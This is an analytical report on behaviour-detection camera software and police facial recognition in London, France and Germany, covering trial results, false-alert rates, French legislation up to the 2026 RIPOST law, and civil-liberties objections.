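Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, tested behaviour alerts at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to September 2023. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* describes this proof of concept (PoC). Software analysed video from cameras about 20 years old and sent alerts to a dashboard for the station's supervisors. The original design ruled out facial recognition, blurred all faces and kept images for 14 days.

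TfL considered 77 uses and chose 11. Some concerned obvious dangers, such as a person on the track, a fall or a weapon. Others concerned usually harmless conduct: sitting on a bench for more than 10 minutes, loitering in the ticket hall for more than 15, or standing over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds. TfL based some of these time limits on past behaviour related to suicide attempts. It also wanted to detect aggression, but it lacked the training data and detected raised arms instead.

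The system generated more than 44,000 alerts. About 19,000 went to supervisors, an average of 55 a day. Most of the others concerned fare evasion. TfL had agreed with the trade unions not to report fare evasion to station staff in real time, because confronting fare evaders can lead to violence.

| Trigger | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Suspected fare evasion | More than 26,000 |
| Entering a closed area | Just over 7,000 |
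| Standing over the yellow line | 2,194 |
| Sitting on a bench | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 |
| Loitering | 453 |
| Raised arms | 66 |
| Weapons | 6 |

These counts include rehearsals, such as a police firearms officer posing with a machete and a handgun. TfL reports no real incident with a weapon.

Many of the errors involved families. The software correctly detected two people passing through a ticket gate together, but they were often a parent and child on the way to school, so TfL excluded people shorter than the gate. It also could not distinguish an e-scooter from a child's scooter, and TfL eventually switched that detector off. The software repeatedly flagged train drivers working at the end of the platform.

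TfL says that staff marked only 1% of alerts as invalid, which probably understates the share that were false. One per cent of the 19,000 alerts sent to staff is 190, and if half of the 644 alerts about bikes and scooters were false, they alone would exceed that number. Staff also did not acknowledge every alert, and they had a separate button for alerts that were correct but needed no action, so an alert about a driver at the platform end would count as a success.

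### From blurred to unblurred faces

After six months, TfL extended the trial and changed its purpose to finding persistent fare evaders, which is impossible if every face is blurred. TfL updated its data protection impact assessment and approved unblurred images of people the software had flagged for fare evasion.

The other new requirements are better evidence of where the system was heading. TfL wanted a reference number for each incident, a way to link incidents involving the same person, a search function, and permission to keep images of repeat offenders for longer than 14 days. Linked incidents amount to a file on one person, even if nobody yet knows that person's name.

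No face-matching software was involved. TfL's storyboards show the procedure instead:

1. A member of the station staff sees someone evade a fare and reports it in TfL's incident app.
2. A revenue inspector looks for an alert on the dashboard that fits the report, and asks the colleague whether the images show the right person.
3. The inspector looks for other alerts that show the same person and links them.
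4. If the linked alerts form a pattern, such as weekday mornings between 7:00 and 7:30, a team waits at the station and stops the person.
5. The inspector interviews the person and passes the evidence to the prosecutions team. The British Transport Police can help with further information.

TfL tested this procedure successfully but did not build a case against anyone with it. Staff submitted only a handful of reports, and the trial ran out of time. The Willesden Green trial still shows how an operator can extend a system that began with blurred faces.

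The procedure also falls outside most legal tests for biometric identification, because a colleague recognises the person from memory, where other systems would use a face template. Ordinary data protection law still applies.

Lydall reports in *AI trials on Tube to tackle the £130m scourge of fare dodging* that TfL's security director, Siwan Hayward, denied that the software was a "facial recognition tool". She was right about the software, but TfL has since supported a separate trial in which the British Transport Police use live facial recognition at some of its stations. According to TfL, that system alerts officers only to people on a police watchlist linked to serious offences. The two projects have different purposes, but a passenger may now pass both kinds of software on one journey.

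### Face searches in French investigations

French investigators who have a clip of an unknown person can search the TAJ, the national criminal records database. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Reconnaissance faciale et contrôle d'identité* (2026), investigators submit a face from a photograph or CCTV image, and the software returns the most similar faces. Police used this method to identify a demonstrator at Sainte-Soline, in western France. The search works the same way whether a witness or an action recognition alert drew attention to the clip.

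The database holds about 17 million records on people the police have arrested or accused, and 9 million frontal portraits, according to Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny*. La Quadrature gives 16.9 million photographs, which may be the number of records. Some of these people were never prosecuted or were acquitted. EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France's police profiling* says that suspects commit an offence by refusing to be photographed, even if they are never convicted of anything else. In October 2024, CNIL reprimanded the interior and justice ministries because too many records were wrong.

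The legal basis for the face searches is thin. A 2012 decree mentions facial recognition only to describe the kind of photograph the database may contain. The Conseil d'État nevertheless upheld the practice in 2022. La Quadrature disagrees and has a complaint pending with the CNIL, arguing that European law requires clear rules on who may search, when and under what supervision.

Facial recognition searches by French police rose from 375,000 in 2019 to nearly a million in 2024. The inspectors who examined the BriefCam video software found one face search. An audit of that software alone would therefore have missed almost all of the police's facial recognition searches.

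### Facial recognition on officers' phones

Until 2022, officers needed a computer in a police station to search for a face. Since then, they have also been able to use the TAJ's facial recognition on their service phones, called NEO. On 16 March 2026, Disclose, the outlet behind the BriefCam revelations, reported that police were photographing people during identity checks and searching for their faces on the spot.

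One of them was Ahmed, an 18-year-old apprentice pastry cook whom officers stopped in Marseille in April 2025. He told Disclose that they pointed large phones at him and his companions and photographed them. According to La Brèche's *Les forces de l'ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026), he did not have to show any papers, and the officers left him alone after seeing that he was in France legally.

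French law allows police to photograph someone to establish their identity only as a last resort, with authorisation from a prosecutor or investigating judge and a written record. It also restricts the TAJ to criminal investigations and individually authorised officers. A 2022 internal police circular prohibited facial recognition during identity checks. The phones still made the search possible, and in 2023 the police inspectorate warned that officers were using the TAJ "very frequently" during street checks.

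The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, told the Senate that the practice was not legal and that standing instructions already covered it. *Reconnaissance faciale policière* (Bernalicis, 2026), a written question from an opposition member of parliament, asked why thousands of officers with no authority to run investigations had access at all. In July, Disclose reported that the checks were continuing. *Reconnaissance faciale* (Léaument, 2026), another opposition question, relays Disclose's findings: several officers said they used the function daily, and some had received no recent instruction to stop.

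The July investigative report also described mistakes. A young woman spent several weeks in immigration detention after officers confused her with someone else, and prosecutors pursued an environmental activist under a false identity. These are individual cases and do not give an error rate.

The gendarmerie's supporters reject the charge of mass surveillance. According to a gendarmerie newspaper that Biometric Update cites, only authorised officers have access, the gendarmerie's phones got the function only in 2025, and a new internal tool has monitored the use of police files since December 2025. An internal memo requires officers to examine the suggested photographs carefully and forbids them to treat a match as evidence. CNIL has begun its own checks, which should show how well these rules work, but nobody yet knows what share of the million searches was illegal.

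None of the reported stops is known to have started with an alert from video analytics, but the phones would reduce the steps between an alert and a name. An officer responding to a fight alert could go to the location it gives and use the phone to get a person's name, without needing the clip or a connection between the two systems.

*Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) found that British police forces were adopting phone apps for on-the-spot identity checks before a possible national rollout. At least one force had also discussed using drone cameras to identify people at protests.

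La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026) reports that French Justice Minister Gérald Darmanin has announced the use of facial recognition to identify people who took part in this autumn's protests. LCP's *Les violences du 17 octobre s'invitent dans une audition de Gérald Darmanin* (2026) reports that the government was responding to looting and violence on the margins of demonstrations on 17 October. Searching for suspected looters is an ordinary use of the TAJ, but if La Quadrature's word "participants" is accurate, the searches could also reach people who only marched.

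### How often an alert is right

The consequences of this chain depend on how many alerts point to the right person. In an invented example, 100,000 people pass a set of cameras in a day, and 10 of them are involved in real incidents. The software detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The share of correct alerts is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.9}{10 \times 0.9 + 99{,}990 \times 0.001} \approx \frac{9}{109} \approx 8\%$$

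So there are 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones. The supplier could still advertise an accuracy of 99.9%, because the software is right about 99,899 of the 100,000 people. Nearly all of those 99,899 people did nothing and were not flagged.

| What changes in the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| The software detects every incident | 10 | 100 | 9% |
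| Only one real incident occurs | 0.9 on average | 100 | 1% |
| The false alert rate falls to 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Improving detection hardly helps, since the false alert rate and the number of real incidents matter much more. A system that works tolerably at a football ground may therefore be useless in a quiet square.

*Reconnaissance faciale* (Rahouadj, 2026) reports that British police scanned 500,000 faces during a six-month test of live facial recognition and received one alert, which was false. Even with a false alert rate of 0.0002%, 500 times lower than in the example, the test produced no correct alerts.

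Willesden Green seems to contradict this, since staff marked so few alerts as invalid. Sitting on a bench is common, so the label is usually correct, but staff were worried about people at risk of suicide, who are rare. If five of the 1,953 people on the benches had been at risk (another invented number), only 0.3% of the alerts would have been useful warnings, even if every label was correct. A buyer should therefore ask how often an alert helped staff find the problem it was meant to reveal, as well as how often the label was right.

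The effect of an alert on the person concerned depends heavily on who responds. If the 109 alerts in the example are about falls, staff may ask about 100 people who are fine whether they need help. If the alerts are about weapons, the same number could face armed police. Suppose a careful operator dismisses nine out of ten false alerts and keeps all the true ones. Officers then approach 19 people, of whom 10 have done nothing. If the officers use their phones to search for all 19 faces, more than half of the names they obtain belong to people who gave no cause for suspicion.

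An alert of this quality is weak grounds for suspicion, but police do not always need such grounds to stop someone. In France, a prosecutor can authorise identity checks in a given area for a given period, and officers then don't have to justify their choice of person by that person's behaviour. An alert can therefore influence whom they choose without appearing in the reasons for the stop.

### Judging people by their conduct

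Some critics argue that the harm begins before anyone tries to identify the person. Software that detects loitering or lying down, they say, singles people out and leads staff to treat them as a problem, although what they are doing is usually lawful. These people don't know which rule they triggered, and the software can't take their reasons into account.

A time limit affects some people more than others. People who are homeless, teenagers with nowhere else to go and older people who need to rest may spend 15 minutes in a ticket hall, which someone with a home and an office rarely does. At Willesden Green, the detector for people on the floor generated several alerts about rough sleepers and beggars at the entrances. TfL says that early alerts let staff monitor the situation remotely and provide "the necessary care and assistance". It gives no figures for how many of these people received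 help and how many had to leave, so readers can't judge whether the alerts did them good.

Being flagged can benefit the person flagged. The system also reported 59 wheelchairs, because the station has no lift and staff wanted to offer help before someone got stuck. The objection is therefore weakest for labels that lead only to an offer of help.

Later steps can add discrimination even if the software treats everyone alike. According to a survey by France's Defender of Rights, cited by La Quadrature, young men seen as Black or Arab are four times as likely as others to face police checks. Officers told Disclose that their colleagues used the phone searches mainly on young people from poor neighbourhoods, people who looked foreign, and environmental or left-wing activists. Groups that the police stop and arrest more often are also likely to have more photographs in the TAJ. If so, a search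 using a clip of the same quality would be more likely to name a member of one of these groups, correctly or not.

There is less evidence about whether such systems deter lawful behaviour. TfL recorded more than 300 alerts after which a supervisor asked passengers over the loudspeakers to stand behind the yellow line, so the alerts clearly changed what staff did. It did not report whether passengers moved, or whether people sat on the benches less. The French cases make deterrence plausible but do not measure it. One person told Disclose that police had scanned their face at a demonstration in support of Palestine, and someone who expects this may stay at home. An operator could measure deterrence fairly easily by counting how many people use the benches before and after the signs go up, both at the test station and at a similar station without the software.

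### The human in the control room

Operators reply that a person always makes the decision, and that staff have watched screens for decades without anyone calling it a violation of rights. They say the software only shows staff which screen to look at.

The Willesden Green case partly supports this reply. TfL's system took no action by itself, and the staff responses TfL describes were mostly mild, such as making an announcement, taking a closer look, or sending a colleague to help. A person can also see at a glance that a supposed fare evader is a six-year-old. Even the fare evasion procedure required an inspector and a second member of staff to agree that the images showed the right person, which is a better check than many automated systems have.

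But human review is a safeguard only if it happens. Supervisors acknowledged 36% of the safeguarding alerts, which included those about the benches and the yellow line. Some responded hours or days later, so TfL had the system acknowledge alerts automatically after an hour. Fare evasion produced more than 300 alerts on some days, which was more than the revenue team could review, and the system also acknowledged those automatically. Ignoring an alert about a bench harms nobody, but it weakens the argument that the monitoring was necessary.

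People are less reliable when judging who someone is. Although the gendarmerie tells its officers to examine matches carefully, Disclose reported serious cases of mistaken identity. In London, Shaun Thompson had to prove his identity even though the officers doubted the match. After an alert, the burden of correcting a mistake falls on the person stopped.

The comparison with ordinary screen-watching also has a weakness, because a supervisor may notice a man on a bench but would not time his stay, save his picture and do the same for the next 1,952 people. However, people who watch screens choose whom to watch, and may choose by age or skin colour. A fixed ten-minute limit could be a fairer way to choose. To show that it is, an operator would have to compare who gets stopped with and without the software, and TfL's review contains no such comparison.

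A buyer can answer these questions by requiring a log that records, for each alert, whether staff dismissed it, whom they sent, whether anyone asked for a name, and whether anyone ran a face search. The police would have to supply some of this information, so the agreement with them should say so before the cameras are connected. The operator could then count the people who had to identify themselves because of a false alert.

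## France's statutory ban on biometrics in algorithmic video, 2023 to 2030

Transport for London moved from blurred to unblurred faces at Willesden Green by updating its own impact assessment. A French operator can't make such a change on its own, because an act of parliament sets the limits. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023, which France passed for the Paris Olympics, allows software to analyse images from security cameras but bans biometrics. The scheme was an experiment due to end in March 2025, but parliament has since extended it to 2030 and to more places.

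### What Article 10 allows

*Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation by the Comité d'évaluation, chaired by Christian Vigouroux, sets out the rules of the experiment. The 2023 law allowed the software to be used only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events whose size or circumstances particularly expose them to terrorism or serious harm to people. The software could run at the venue, in the surrounding area, and on the public transport and roads that lead there. It had to work in real time, so it could not be used to search recordings for an offender.

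The software may detect only events that the government has listed in advance. A decree of August 2023 names eight: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, people or vehicles in a prohibited area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, overcrowding and fires.

Article 10 bans biometric identification, the processing of biometric data, and facial recognition. It also bans automated links to other files of personal data, so an alert can't trigger a search of the criminal records database. The software may only draw attention to a listed event. An alert can't by itself justify a prosecution or any other decision about a person, and staff must remain in control of the software at all times.

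Each use needs authorisation from the prefect, the state's representative in the area. Under the 2023 rules, an authorisation could last up to a month. The operator must inform the public and keep logs for 12 months, but passers-by have no right to object.

The list of events excludes more than the ban on biometrics does. The French railway SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP had planned operational tests in 2024 of software that finds the owner of an abandoned bag by clothing colour and general shape. Both companies considered this non-biometric. They cancelled the tests anyway, according to the committee, partly because the new law allowed software to detect a bag but not to look for its owner. (The 2024 trial that La Quadrature du Net complained about was only a technical evaluation.)

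### Why the Conseil constitutionnel accepted it

Members of parliament referred the law to the Conseil constitutionnel, which can review French laws before they take effect. OLN (2023), a group of civil liberties associations, submitted objections to Article 10 on behalf of five organisations, but the Conseil upheld the article in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC* (2023).

The judges had to balance preventing threats to public order against the right to privacy. According to the Comité d'évaluation's summary, they found the balance acceptable because of several safeguards taken together. The law covered only certain events and limited how long each authorisation could last. The public would know about the software, and people could challenge an authorisation in court. The software would detect only events on the government's list, use no facial recognition or biometric identification, and stay under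 human control.

The Conseil constitutionnel added one condition. The law said that a prefect "may" end an authorisation when the reasons for it no longer apply, but the Conseil held that the prefect must do so immediately.

The ban on biometrics was therefore one of several reasons supporting the scheme. A later law could keep the ban and still weaken that case, for instance by no longer limiting the scheme to major events.

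### What the software did in 2024

The Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the city of Cannes took part. Between April and December 2024 they used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. The French company Wintics supplied the three Paris operators and its competitor Videtics supplied Cannes. A third company won a regional contract, but nobody used its software.

Both products sent the control room alerts that gave only the type of event and the camera, without marking the person or object on the screen. At SNCF, the software drew outlines around people and objects to check whether the conditions for an alert were met, then immediately discarded the outlines. The software didn't go on learning from the footage.

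The results varied greatly between events. In the table, "useful" means that the operator considered an alert relevant to its work.

| Event | Results |
|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a prohibited area | RATP, Olympics: 1,222 correct alerts, 324 false, 11 useful |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics: 21 alerts, none false |
| Overcrowding | Paris police, Paralympics: 401 alerts, 42 of them false |
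| Crowd movement | Too few alerts to judge |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics: 42 correct alerts, 151 false, 2 useful |
| Weapon | Cannes only: false alarms from outstretched arms and people scratching their noses; better results later |
| Fire | Both products confused fires with car headlights and illuminated signs |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Paris police gave up after the first tests; in Cannes the software took a pavement for a person |

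The fall detector is the easiest of the eight to justify, but it was one of the two that worked worst. The version the Paris police tested couldn't tell a person from any other object of similar size. Wintics said these limits were known when the state awarded the contract. Such results would make it hard for an operator to show that the detector is necessary. But both products come from a 2023 tender, and the committee accepted that better software could change that assessment.

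Even correct alerts were seldom useful. Many alerts about prohibited areas concerned maintenance staff. During the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms, and none required anyone to go and look. SNCF counted seven interventions in the whole experiment, and the Paris police counted one. RATP claims 62, but the committee says only that 62 cases went to the security control room and that some led to an intervention.

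The committee called the number of interventions extremely low for the money and equipment involved. Police were present in large numbers during the Games and usually noticed problems before the software did. The software was most useful at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, where it watched a large uninhabited area that officers couldn't patrol continuously. Nobody knows how much the software missed, because the operators rarely had people watch the same footage for comparison.

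The abandoned-object detector sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for luggage. This error matters for people's rights as well as for accuracy.

### Whether the data were biometric

In section 5.2.2 of its report, the committee found that the algorithms used neither biometric data nor identifying details such as the colour of someone's clothes. It then asked whether detecting a silhouette might count as biometric, and whether staff may lawfully use an alert to find the same person on other cameras. It noted that the point is disputed and answered yes "at this stage". The wording is ambiguous, but it most likely means that the committee considered this use of alerts lawful.

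The committee cites only legal evidence, namely the Conseil d'État's opinion on the bill and the Senate's position. Both date from before the state had chosen any software, and they describe what the software would be allowed to do. The committee doesn't cite any test in which someone tried to identify people from the outlines.

La Quadrature du Net told the committee that silhouettes could be biometric data. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, went further, saying that the system made it possible to identify a person's gait. The committee replied that the permitted uses excluded any collection of gait data. Nothing in the alerts suggests that the software recognised anyone's gait, so the Ligue's claim goes beyond the evidence. But gait recognition often works from a sequence of outlines, and SNCF's software drew outlines, so it may briefly have held the data needed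 to recognise a gait.

Article 10 of the French law bans the processing of biometric data without mentioning a purpose, whereas Article 9 of the GDPR restricts such data only if the operator processes them to identify someone uniquely. CNIL's 2022 criteria also consider purpose. According to the committee, the Conseil constitutionnel defines biometric data as characteristics that "allow or confirm" a person's unique identification. If "allow" refers to what the data make possible, a fall detector that computes distinctive joint positions would be illegal in France even if nobody used it to identify anyone. The committee missed this consequence because it treated the French ban as a restatement of the GDPR's.

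A leakage test with volunteers would do much to settle the matter. During calibration, the software can display what it has detected, so a tester may be able to get those outlines from the supplier. If an adaptive attacker does no better than guessing, the operator has much better evidence than a legal opinion. If the attacker succeeds, the operator needs different software or a different reading of the law.

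The ban on biometrics doesn't prevent identification by other means, and the committee acknowledged that staff could follow a person by eye from camera to camera. At the Gare du Nord, the software alerted an operator to someone on the Eurostar tracks, and the police later arrested the person further away. In another case, SNCF staff fined someone for entering a closed tunnel. The official record names the operator who saw the offence on screen but doesn't mention the software. The committee found this logical because a human had established the offence. The omission also means that a defence lawyer reading the file wouldn't learn that an algorithm had pointed the operator to the camera, as happened for years with BriefCam.

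### The finding on civil liberties and the objections to it

The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the experiment "in its current state" did not infringe civil liberties in design or in practice. It found no discrimination, no breach of the rules on storing data and no use outside the permitted events and places.

Two decisions are good evidence that the operators took the limits seriously. RATP wanted to test the detection of crowd movements with its own staff in a closed station, but dropped the idea because it wasn't sure that the law allowed it. During the Olympics, a beech marten damaged fibre-optic cables on three consecutive nights. Before they knew the cause, the Paris police considered using the software to detect approaching intruders, but decided that the law didn't cover the case. Officers identified the animal by watching the footage themselves.

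The Defender of Rights accepted that the short list of events reduces the risk of discrimination, but she objected to how the scheme worked in practice. She pointed out that the prefect of police signed the authorisation for the start of the Olympics on 25 July, the day before the opening ceremony, and published it five days later. People therefore couldn't challenge it in time, although the Conseil constitutionnel had relied on the right to go to court as one of the safeguards. The committee agreed that the delay had weakened this right. The Defender proposed publishing authorisations at least 48 hours in advance.

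She also doubted that staff are really free to disagree with an alert, and she warned of bias. The software could mistake equipment that a disabled person needs for a prohibited object, or an operator could use it to locate groups of people standing around in poor neighbourhoods. The committee found no case of either, but the software did mistake homeless people for luggage, which shows that her concern about misidentification was realistic.

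La Quadrature du Net objected to the experiment itself. It called the Games a pretext for introducing a technology that politicians already intended to keep, and accused the organisers of treating fundamental rights as something to suspend inside a test zone. Its complaint is about what the rules permit, so a finding that operators obeyed them doesn't address it.

The committee had less evidence about the public than about the operators. SNCF received no requests or questions about the software during the Olympics, and 32 people visited its information page. Passengers may not have minded the software, or they may not have seen the posters about it. Some posters were only A4 size, and the committee's members often failed to notice the posters themselves.

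In a survey the committee commissioned of 1,005 people, 81% supported AI cameras that spot dangerous situations without recognising anyone, and 76% supported cameras that recognise a particular person or some of their physical characteristics. If most people accept both, a government that wanted to remove the ban on biometrics might not face strong public opposition. In the same survey, 62% expected AI to make general surveillance commonplace.

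The committee had one panel for independent members and another for users of the software, including the police and the transport companies, so it wasn't wholly independent of the scheme. But its harsh judgement of the software's usefulness suggests that the users didn't control the outcome.

### Fears of a first step

Section 5.4.5 of the report addresses the fear that action recognition will make more intrusive tools easier to introduce. CNIL warned in 2019 that experiments shouldn't accustom people to intrusive surveillance. La Quadrature told the committee that it expected facial and emotion recognition to follow. The committee replied that the risk was real but depended on a future political choice that was not the committee's to make.

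Other parts of the report show more clearly where the pressure comes from. Some staff who worked with the software wanted it to detect violence and vandalism, help with later investigations and search for people automatically in real time. Officials in Cannes wanted to track number plates and search for "a white truck". The Paris police wanted to switch the software on at short notice after an incident, without having to link it to a sporting event.

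The committee asked whether a future law should allow searches by similar appearance, such as the colour of someone's clothes, while keeping the ban on biometric identification. SNCF had been unable to use this function because of the list of events. The committee also asked about detecting fights, which it called delicate because the software would have to analyse behaviour.

These requests support part of the critics' prediction, because the users asked for more before the experiment was over. But most of the requests would leave the ban on facial recognition in place, and the government's delegation for the Olympics spoke against using facial recognition in this field. A real-time search for people could conflict with the ban, depending on whether the software compares clothes or bodies.

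### How the experiment reached 2030

Parliament first tried to extend the experiment through a law on security in public transport, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck down the extension on 24 April 2025, after the original experiment had expired. According to La Quadrature du Net (2025), the judges rejected it on procedural grounds because an amendment must have at least an indirect link with the original bill, and they found none. They didn't decide whether a longer experiment would respect privacy.

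The government then put the extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, lists it as Article 35, among other measures first introduced for the 2024 Games. This time the extension survived, and the experiment could run until 2027.

The Olympic delegation had already argued for it in the evaluation report, on the grounds that mountain venues cover large unfenced areas, much like the site at Vaires-sur-Marne where the software had been most useful. That is a sensible reason to use the software to detect intruders on a mountainside, but it is less convincing as a case for an experiment that was due to end about two years before the Winter Games. La Quadrature again called the Olympics a pretext.

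The third extension came in the RIPOST law of 2026, whose name abbreviates a title about "immediate responses" to threats to public order. The interior minister behind the law, Laurent Nuñez, had sat on the evaluation committee's panel of users in 2024, when he was prefect of police. The measure was Article 19 in the Sénat, the upper house, where its heading referred explicitly to prolonging the experiment and widening its scope. It became Article 50 of the final law.

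According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the software may now also be used around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm to people, either permanently because of their nature or in exceptional circumstances. A ministerial order will name the buildings, but the list was still unknown in September.

| | Law of 2023 | After the RIPOST law |
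|---|---|---|
| End of the experiment | 31 March 2025 | 2030 |
| Where the software may run | Major events, their surroundings and the transport serving them | Also around particularly exposed buildings and places |
| Longest authorisation | One month | Three months, renewable while the threat lasts |
| Biometrics | Banned | No change reported |

La Quadrature argues that the authorities interpret the risk of terrorism very broadly. Its example, Taylor Swift's concerts, is a poor one, since organisers cancelled three of them in Vienna in August 2024 because of a planned attack. The group's point about time is much stronger. The authorisation for a concert ends with the concert, but a building that is exposed by its nature stays exposed, so a prefect could renew its authorisation every three months until 2030. In 2023 the Conseil constitutionnel added the condition that a prefect must end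 an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply, but this gives little protection when the reasons are permanent.

The Conseil d'État, which also advises the government on bills, had commented on this pattern in March, noting the growing number of measures that governments first justify by exceptional circumstances or terrorism and later make permanent or extend in stages (*Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien*, 2026). The remark was about the bill as a whole, but it closely fits the history of Article 10.

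The Conseil d'État also said that a restriction's constitutionality must be judged together with other measures that serve the same aim. This matters for the RIPOST law, which, according to La Quadrature, also extends the storage of data from number-plate readers to a year and makes the data easier to access. Article 10 forbids automated links between such files and the video software, but an officer with access to both could compare the times by hand.

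The Conseil constitutionnel ruled on the law on 14 August 2026, in decision 2026-915 DC. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that the Conseil upheld most of the text and struck down several provisions. The decision left Article 50 in place.

### Shops, schools and a bridge

Article 10 authorises only the uses it describes. The evaluation committee found that some local authorities and private companies were using similar software without such authorisation, and called on the state to stop them.

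The largest example is in shops, where the French company Veesion sells software that analyses customers' gestures and alerts staff to a possible theft. CNIL told Veesion that the product didn't comply with the law, and the company asked the Conseil d'État to suspend that finding. In June 2024 the urgent applications judge refused, noting that Article 10 covers the security of major events and that Veesion's software has a different purpose. The judge saw no serious reason to doubt CNIL's view, which is a clear but provisional assessment. La Quadrature's statement that the Conseil d'État declared the software illegal is therefore imprecise.

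Since 1995, shops that are particularly exposed to assault or theft have been allowed to film their customers, according to a committee report by the Assemblée nationale. A bill by Paul Midy, a member of parliament from President Macron's camp, would have let them analyse the images with software too. The version the Assemblée nationale provisionally adopted allowed the software to report predetermined events that may reveal a risk of theft, and required shops to inform customers in advance.

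Other members proposed amendments in the Assemblée nationale to give the bill the same limits as the Olympic law. One copied the ban on biometric data and facial recognition, along with the rule that software may only draw attention to an event. Another would have made the scheme an experiment until the end of 2031, and a third proposed staff training and a public evaluation. Within about three years, Article 10 had become a model for legislation on a quite different subject.

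The French model fits shops badly because detecting a "risk of theft" means guessing what a customer intends to do, whereas a person on railway tracks is plainly visible. Inferring intentions from gestures may also count as emotion recognition under the EU AI Act, even if French law bans biometrics.

Midy's bill stalled, so he proposed its contents as an amendment to the RIPOST law. The joint committee of the two houses removed the amendment. Shops therefore still have no legal basis for the software, but La Quadrature reports they continue to install it on a large scale.

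Nice used software to detect vehicles that stopped for too long outside schools. The Conseil d'État ruled against the city in January 2026, holding that the general law on street cameras doesn't authorise this kind of automated analysis. The ruling confirms that a French city needs specific legal authority for such analysis, even if the software doesn't identify anyone.

The department of Loire-Atlantique tested a similar argument when it installed analysis software on the Saint-Nazaire bridge in June 2023. The prefecture objected, and the department challenged the objection in court.

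### Whether the exclusion held

The ban on biometrics seems to have held, at least on paper. The evaluation committee found no facial recognition in the 2024 experiment. In its account of the RIPOST law, La Quadrature criticises the new end date, the new places and the longer authorisations, but doesn't mention any loosening of the ban. The group has opposed the scheme since 2023 and is unlikely to have missed such a change. Members of parliament also tried to copy the ban into the bill on shops, which suggests that many of them regard it as a condition for legalising this kind of software.

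Whether the software complies with the ban in practice is less certain, because nobody has published a test of the data. The ban covers biometric data as well as facial recognition, and the only official finding that the software complies with the biometric data part is based on legal opinions. The longer authorisations make a test more important, because a camera outside one building films the same people repeatedly, unlike a camera at a concert.

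Most of the other safeguards the Conseil constitutionnel listed in 2023 are still in the law, but the two that limited the software to short periods around major events have become much weaker. La Quadrature was right that the experiment would grow, but so far it has expanded to more places and longer periods without adding the facial recognition the group predicted.

An assessor in France should watch the decree at least as closely as the ban. The decree's list of eight events stopped SNCF from searching for the owners of bags, even though the company didn't consider such a search biometric. Parliament left the list to the government, which can amend it by decree after asking CNIL for its opinion, so fights could be added without a parliamentary vote. When an operator presents its authorisation, the assessor should compare the events it names with the current decree, check that the building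 is on the ministerial list, and ask how many times the prefect has renewed the authorisation.

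## Converting people to stick figures in German police trials

France limits video analytics mainly by law, allowing the software to detect only a short list of events. German police forces also point to a technical safeguard. Their software converts people into stick figures before it judges what they are doing, so the step that raises the alarm can work without faces. Mannheim, in the state of Baden-Württemberg, has tested this since December 2018, and Hamburg and Berlin have followed.

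### What the software processes and what officers see

The Mannheim police work with Fraunhofer IOSB, an applied research institute in Karlsruhe. *Hier wird die Überwachung getestet, die so viele Städte wollen* (Schwarzbeck, 2025) describes the system for netzpolitik.org, a news site that campaigns for civil liberties. The software lays a skeleton over each person and analyses how the limbs move. It looks mainly for hitting, kicking, pushing and choking, but also has labels for harmless actions such as dancing, cycling and hugging, to tell them apart from attacks. The police say it should detect aggressive postures too. An assessor should query this, because inferring an aggressive attitude can count as emotion recognition under the EU AI Act.

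When the software finds a suspicious movement, an alarm sounds at police headquarters. A window shows the scene inside a yellow rectangle, with the live picture from the same camera next to it. An officer then decides whether to send a patrol.

Even with the conversion to skeletons, ordinary footage from all the cameras goes to headquarters, where officers watch it on a wall of screens. The police keep it for at least 72 hours, for up to 28 days if it is relevant to their work, and for longer if they need it as evidence.

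The developers are aiming for a "black monitor", a screen that stays dark until the software detects something. Baden-Württemberg's interior ministry said in *Stand der Umsetzung des intelligenten Videoschutzes* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025), a reply to the state parliament, that this monitor was running alongside the conventional screens.

| Who or what | What is available in Mannheim |
|---|---|
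| The classifier | Joint positions |
| Officers at the ordinary screens | Live video, with or without an alert |
| The officer who handles an alert | The marked scene and live video |
| Investigators | Recordings, for at least 72 hours |
| Developers | Staged scenes and data from real alarms |

In July 2023, Hamburg's police began trying the Mannheim software on four cameras at Hansaplatz, a square near the central station. According to the announcement in Euro Security's *Polizeiarbeit der Zukunft*, the system recorded no biometric data, did not determine anyone's age, gender or ethnicity, and did not store the data the software generated. The claim about biometric data is easier to defend under the GDPR's definition than under the AI Act's wider one.

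### Eight years of testing and few figures

The Polizeipräsidium Mannheim (2019) said in reply to a freedom of information request that it still had no fully working software in June 2019, half a year after the launch. The trial was supposed to take five years, but the state extended it to the end of 2026 because the software was not ready for the market.

The ministry told parliament in *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2023) that the results were by then "very reliable and robust". It added that alarms served only to develop the software and that nobody logged them in a standard form, so they could not be compared in detail with real incidents. It is hard to see how the ministry could judge reliability without that comparison.

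According to the reply, officers watching the ordinary screens noticed 552 relevant incidents in the first ten months of 2023, just under two a day, and colleagues intervened immediately in 334 of them. Any evaluation of the software should measure what its alarms add to this baseline.

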